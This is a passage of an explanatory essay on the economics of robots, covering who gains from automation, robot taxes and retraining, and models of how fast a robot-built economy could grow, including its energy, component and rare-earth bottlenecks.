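Workers at French firms that bought robots received little of the benefit. Value added per hour (roughly, sales minus purchased inputs, divided by hours worked) rose about 9.5%, while hourly wages rose 0.9%. About a tenth of the productivity gain therefore reached wages, compared with about a third of gains from other sources, such as a valuable patent. When Acemoglu and colleagues gave larger firms more weight, the wage increase disappeared. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the German study by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, similarly found that robots raised productivity but not wages.

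The rest of the gains from robots go to the firm's owners, its customers and the robot's maker. Customers gain most when firms compete hard on price, and many of them are also workers, so ordinary people benefit more than their wages show. But saving a little on each parcel doesn't compensate someone who has lost a warehouse job.

### Robot taxes, retraining and wider ownership

The best argument for a robot tax is that many tax systems favour machines over workers. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more but equipment and software at about 5%. A firm may therefore automate a task even when the machine is no more productive than the worker. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) estimated that a robot tax of 1% to 3.7% would best balance lower inequality against lost output. On a $200,000 Digit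 robot, that is at most $7,400, less than 2% of its five-year cost to a buyer, so the tax would change few purchasing decisions.

A larger robot tax would slow adoption more, but it would also push production towards countries without one. It would also need a legal definition of a robot, and data providers can't agree on a definition even for counting investment. Ending tax breaks that favour equipment over labour would avoid the need to define a robot.

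Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) describes a drivers' union that wants robotaxi companies to fund job training and grants, and proposes capping the number of robotaxis. A fee per vehicle would be simple to collect, because a city can count the cars. But the union has no aggregate data on its members' lost income, so it would be difficult to set the fee or decide who should receive the money. Caps would protect drivers' income for a time, but if Waymo's safety record holds up, they would also lead to more injuries than there would be without them.

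Retraining helps some people for a while. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) examined an American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, so access depended partly on luck, and the paper used this to estimate the programme's effect. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end they no longer earned more each year. Programmes that train carefully selected applicants for particular local employers have done better in randomised trials, though the selection makes them hard to extend to everyone. The German results also suggest that retraining misses many of the people affected, because young people whom factories never hired don't qualify as displaced workers.

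Wider ownership of capital would give more people a share of the profits, whether or not robots affect their own jobs. A public fund could buy shares and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does from a fund built on oil income. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that Alaska's dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work. The payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, so the finding provides little evidence about the effects of a dividend large enough to live on.

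Such a fund would need to own much more than robot makers. Agility's entire $2.5 billion valuation comes to about $7 per American, and Figure's $39 billion to about $115. Companies that use robots, such as retailers and carmakers, will probably earn much of the profit from automation, so a broad fund would capture more of it and lose less if the humanoid boom collapsed. The government would have to buy the shares through taxes or borrowing, and a fund started today might take decades to pay a useful dividend. Unemployment benefits would reach displaced workers much sooner, as would wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the pay lost by someone who takes a lower-paid job.

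## How fast the economy could grow if robots built robots

So far, people have built the robots that compete with them for work. If robots could do that job too, along with the mining, construction and repairs that it depends on, the number of robots and the economy's output could both grow without more human workers. This hasn't started yet, but some researchers calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Others expect much slower growth, because a few tasks that machines can't do may hold back all the rest.

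### A model of machines that make machines

In today's economy, extra machines soon run short of people to operate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts capital's share of all earnings at about a quarter. On the textbook assumption that this share also measures what capital contributes to production, doubling every machine and building while the workforce stays the same multiplies output by only

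$$2^{0.25} \approx 1.19$$

or 19% more. Much of the second set of lathes would stand idle. But if robots run the lathes, a factory owner can double the lathes and the robots together, and output doubles too.

Let $R$ be the stock of robots, including the factories, mines and power stations needed to make them. In a year, each unit of this stock produces $p$ units of new stock, and a fraction $d$ wears out. Then

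$$\frac{dR}{dt} = (p-d)\,R, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{p-d}$$

where $T$ is the doubling time. If a robot and its share of the plant reproduce their own value once a year ($p = 1$) and a fifth wears out ($d = 0.2$), the stock doubles in about 0.87 years. If $p$ is 0.3, doubling takes 6.9 years, eight times as long, because two-thirds of production now goes on replacing worn-out equipment. After ten years the first stock has grown about 3,000-fold and the second 2.7-fold. At $p = 0.2$ there is no growth at all.

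This version reinvests all output. If people consumed half of it in the first case, the growth rate would be $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ and output would double in 2.3 years.

The payback times for Agility's Digit robot give a rough idea of what $p$ might be today. If Digit worked at a person's speed, it would pay for itself in 1.4 years and $p$ would be about 0.7. At half that speed, payback would take 3.8 years and $p$ would be about 0.27. With a five-year life, the doubling times would be 1.4 years and about ten years, respectively. Both are optimistic, because Digit can't build another Digit, but they show how strongly growth depends on a robot's speed.

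### The industrial explosion argument

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the best-known case for very fast growth in a 2025 note for Forethought. They expect this growth, which they call an "industrial explosion," to begin only after AI has taken over most thinking work, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data on them. They describe three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs. They base the tripling on the gap between the best firms and average ones, which is weak evidence because the best firms may also have better machines or products that are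 easier to make.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers, and the feedback loop begins. The third stage, which is far more speculative, is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first compares American manufacturing's value added in 2022, about $2.6 trillion, with the $5.4 trillion of physical capital it used. At that rate, the capital would take about two years to produce its own value. They then assume that AI would run the factories two to four times as productively, which brings the estimate down to a year or less. But the $5.4 trillion covers only manufacturers' own factories and equipment. A growing robot economy would also need more power stations, which take longer to produce their own value.

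The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years because new factories cost money and can't be built in weeks, then shorten it to about a year to allow for cheap AI labour. They reasonably give this method less weight, since it assumes a robot that can do every physical task.

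They also expect growth to speed up. In many industries costs fall as production rises, and they infer that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every third one, the successive groups of three would take

$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 6 \text{ years}$$

so the number of robots would become infinite within six years. Something physical must stop it earlier. Davidson and Hadshar take their speed limit from animals that can double their numbers in days (fruit flies) or about six weeks (rats).

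These estimates come from a self-described rough research note and are not entirely consistent. The main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but an appendix gives one "on the order of a few years".

### What industry accounts imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from much better data. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The method is set out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. If $x$ lists the output of every industry, the fastest steady growth rate $g$ satisfies

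$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $Ax$ is the material that production uses up, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment, and $gBx$ is the new equipment needed to expand every industry at rate $g$. The equation determines the growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. That mix contains far more machinery and metal and far fewer consumer goods than today's economy.

Binder assumes that machines can do all the work but that no other technology improves. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it works almost without stopping. After allowing for construction time and poorer ores, output doubles in 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in an emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. Robots are a small part of the total cost, so even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in just over two years at the rate factories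 run now. Copying the steelworks, machine shops and power stations takes most of the time.

These speeds assume an economy already built for growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from the current American economy and keeps consumption from falling. Energy is the slowest essential industry to expand. Under the most plausible assumptions, its output takes four to five years to double the first time, and in a typical case the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. So "doubling every year" is a poor description of the first five years, even if the rest of the argument is right.

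### Why a small task can limit the whole

Imagine a factory with 100 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year. A robot takes 100 hours to build, so the factory makes 2,000 a year. Machines then take over 95 of those hours, but a person still has to align the joints by hand, which takes five. If all 100 workers switch to aligning joints, the factory can make

$$\frac{100 \times 2{,}000}{5} = 40{,}000 \text{ robots a year}$$

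or 20 times as many. After that, a second assembly hall full of machines adds nothing, although the remaining task was only 5% of the original work. If only ten of the workers have the skill to do it, the limit is 4,000 robots, and their pay will presumably rise.

Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue that such tasks matter little. A 20-fold expansion takes more than four doublings, and by then engineers would probably have automated the last task. This is plausible if the task is merely awkward to automate, but less convincing if the people who do it are in the wrong place or take years to train, as with the experienced engineers who keep chip factories running.

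*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a model of the whole economy in which every task is essential and the slowest ones, or "weak links", hold back total output. Jones and Tonetti base the model on about 70 years of American data, in which automation drove most productivity growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Growth accelerates in their simulations, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

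Output per person over the next 75 years looks much the same in two versions of Jones and Tonetti's model. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the other, people always do a few of the tasks, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. The paper is an early draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers may change, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated.

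Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if automation spreads gradually, at a pace based on its history, while Binder calculates what happens once it is complete, so their results conflict less than they seem to. They disagree mainly about how soon machines could do nearly all physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that hardware is already good enough. Tesla's trouble with Optimus's hands is evidence against the claim about hardware, and the low success rate of robot models on unfamiliar tasks makes the claim about AI uncertain.

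Two other models help show what the answer depends on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks without which output can't grow indefinitely. If computing power is limited, people may keep doing such a task because automating it is very expensive. If computing power grows without limit, they keep doing it only if no amount of computing could automate it. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, simulates growth as more computing power automates more tasks. It makes rapid investment costly and can include an input in fixed supply, such as land. But it doesn't separate manual tasks from mental ones, so a simulation in which AI automates everything assumes that capable robots arrive along with the software and can't be evidence that they will.

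### Construction, energy, mining and demand

Construction time slows growth because a half-built factory produces nothing. If new plant takes $L$ years to start work, the growth rate $g$ in the simple model becomes the solution of

$$g = p\,e^{-gL} - d$$

The table uses $p = 1$ and $d = 0.2$ again.

| Delay before new plant works | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years |
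| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.1 years |

A two-year delay makes the doubling time more than twice as long, but growth is still very fast. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that a new robot factory could take six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Permits probably explain part of that difference. They may be a bigger obstacle for energy, since a new high-voltage line in a Western country can take ten years to plan, approve and build. Binder replies that some places would allow the robots, and that places that refuse them would lose business to those places. This is a good argument against a permanent halt but a weaker one against delay, because a factory abroad doesn't help a region that is waiting for a power line.

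Energy also limits growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* shows that an economy cannot keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry can reproduce its own equipment, including the inputs it buys. Power generation needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Binder expects oil to run short once the economy has grown severalfold, and switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

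Metals look less restrictive. Copper ore now averages about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that in an economy five times as large, miners would dig ore with 0.25% copper and need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses. Poorer metal ores would lengthen the doubling time by only about a week.

That reasoning is safe for copper, which has a substitute, but riskier for inputs that have none. A reader of Binder's series argues that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, since they are very complex to make and production takes a long time to expand. Binder answers that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but concedes that the tables may hide the problem inside a larger industry. As the joint-aligning example shows, an input's share of the cost is a poor guide to what happens when it runs out.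 Even 400 industries are too few to show every part that only a handful of factories can make.

Another reader asks who would buy all this output. Even if human consumption set the limit, output could still double a few times. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But people who lost their wages to robots might not have the income to buy it. Governments could keep production growing without consumers by competing to build weapons. China already has a pronounced imbalance between strong supply and weak domestic demand, according to an official quoted in People's Daily's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026).

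### The parts that go into a robot

Denain and Rivière also estimate how many humanoids the world could build each year from its current output of each component. They assume that every part goes to humanoids and none to cars or factory machines, so the real limits are lower.

| Component | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
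| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The tightest limit on production is the supply of reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Doubling the supply of reducers could raise the number of robots above 500,000, but doubling the supply of motors alone would not. Bearings don't limit production either, because factories already make tens of billions a year.

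That is about nine times the number of humanoids the industry is likely to ship in 2026, but only half of what Tesla says its first Optimus line will eventually make. Robots with complicated hands also need more reducers than the simple design in this calculation. However, suppliers can expand, since reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030.

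By one estimate, production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. Making ten million a year would take about 20 very large factories and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. To reach that level from roughly 54,000 humanoids in 2026, production would have to grow about 3.7-fold every year. In the Second World War, American tank production grew 4.5-fold a year and fighter production 2.8-fold. These figures leave out robots that build robots, so growth on this scale is conceivable with human workers alone. There would still be few robots compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

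Rare-earth magnets, which make small motors powerful, are a political risk as well as an industrial one. Australian Mining Review's *China suspends ban on exports to US* (2025) reports that China produces more than 90% of them. Engineers can design motors without rare earths, but these motors are usually heavier for the same force, and the extra weight matters more in a robot's wrist than in a pump.

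Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), these include dysprosium and terbium, which are needed to make high-performance magnets. China announced much broader controls in October 2025 and then suspended them. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. The April licensing requirement remains in force.

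China also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and it has prohibited SoftBank from buying ABB's robotics business there. If robots began to multiply quickly, they would probably do so first in China or in countries that China chose to sell parts to. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival.

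### Measured growth and what to watch for

The last column shows how long each quantity would take to double if it kept growing at the measured rate.

| Measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, world, 2025 | 9% | 8 years |
| New industrial robots, world, 2025 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Professional service robots sold, 2025 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Industrial robots made in China, January–October 2026 | 32.3% | 2.5 years |
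| Humanoids made, 2022–2025 | about 300% | 6 months |

The first three rows come from IFR, the humanoid figure from Denain and Rivière, and the Chinese output from 王's *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (2026). The number of humanoids is growing fast enough for an industrial explosion, but from a tiny base, and most are for shows and research. The number of industrial robots, which do real factory work, is growing far too slowly. To double the 5 million in use within a year, factories would have to install about 5.2 million, including replacements for those that wear out. That is almost nine times as many as they installed in 2025.

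A country's stock of robots can grow faster without any feedback loop, as it has in China. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that the country's stock doubled in three years, with people building and installing the machines. A few more years of growth at that rate would therefore not show that robots had begun to reproduce themselves. Today's slow growth also doesn't refute Binder or Davidson and Hadshar, because their calculations start once machines can do nearly all the work.

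A better measure is the number of human hours that go into a robot, including its parts, its factory and its repairs. If that number fell by 90% while robot output doubled every year or two, the case for an explosion would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if power stations and reducer factories were expanding at the same pace, because most of the work of building robots would happen in specialised plants. *Toward deep automation* is probably right that machines can make machines without humanoids assembling humanoids.

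The economists' view would gain support if AI took over most office and design work but industrial output still grew by only a few per cent a year. It would also gain support if robots did 95% of the work in many factories while waits for electricians, gearboxes or grid connections grew longer. An early sign would be rising prices for those inputs while robot prices fell.
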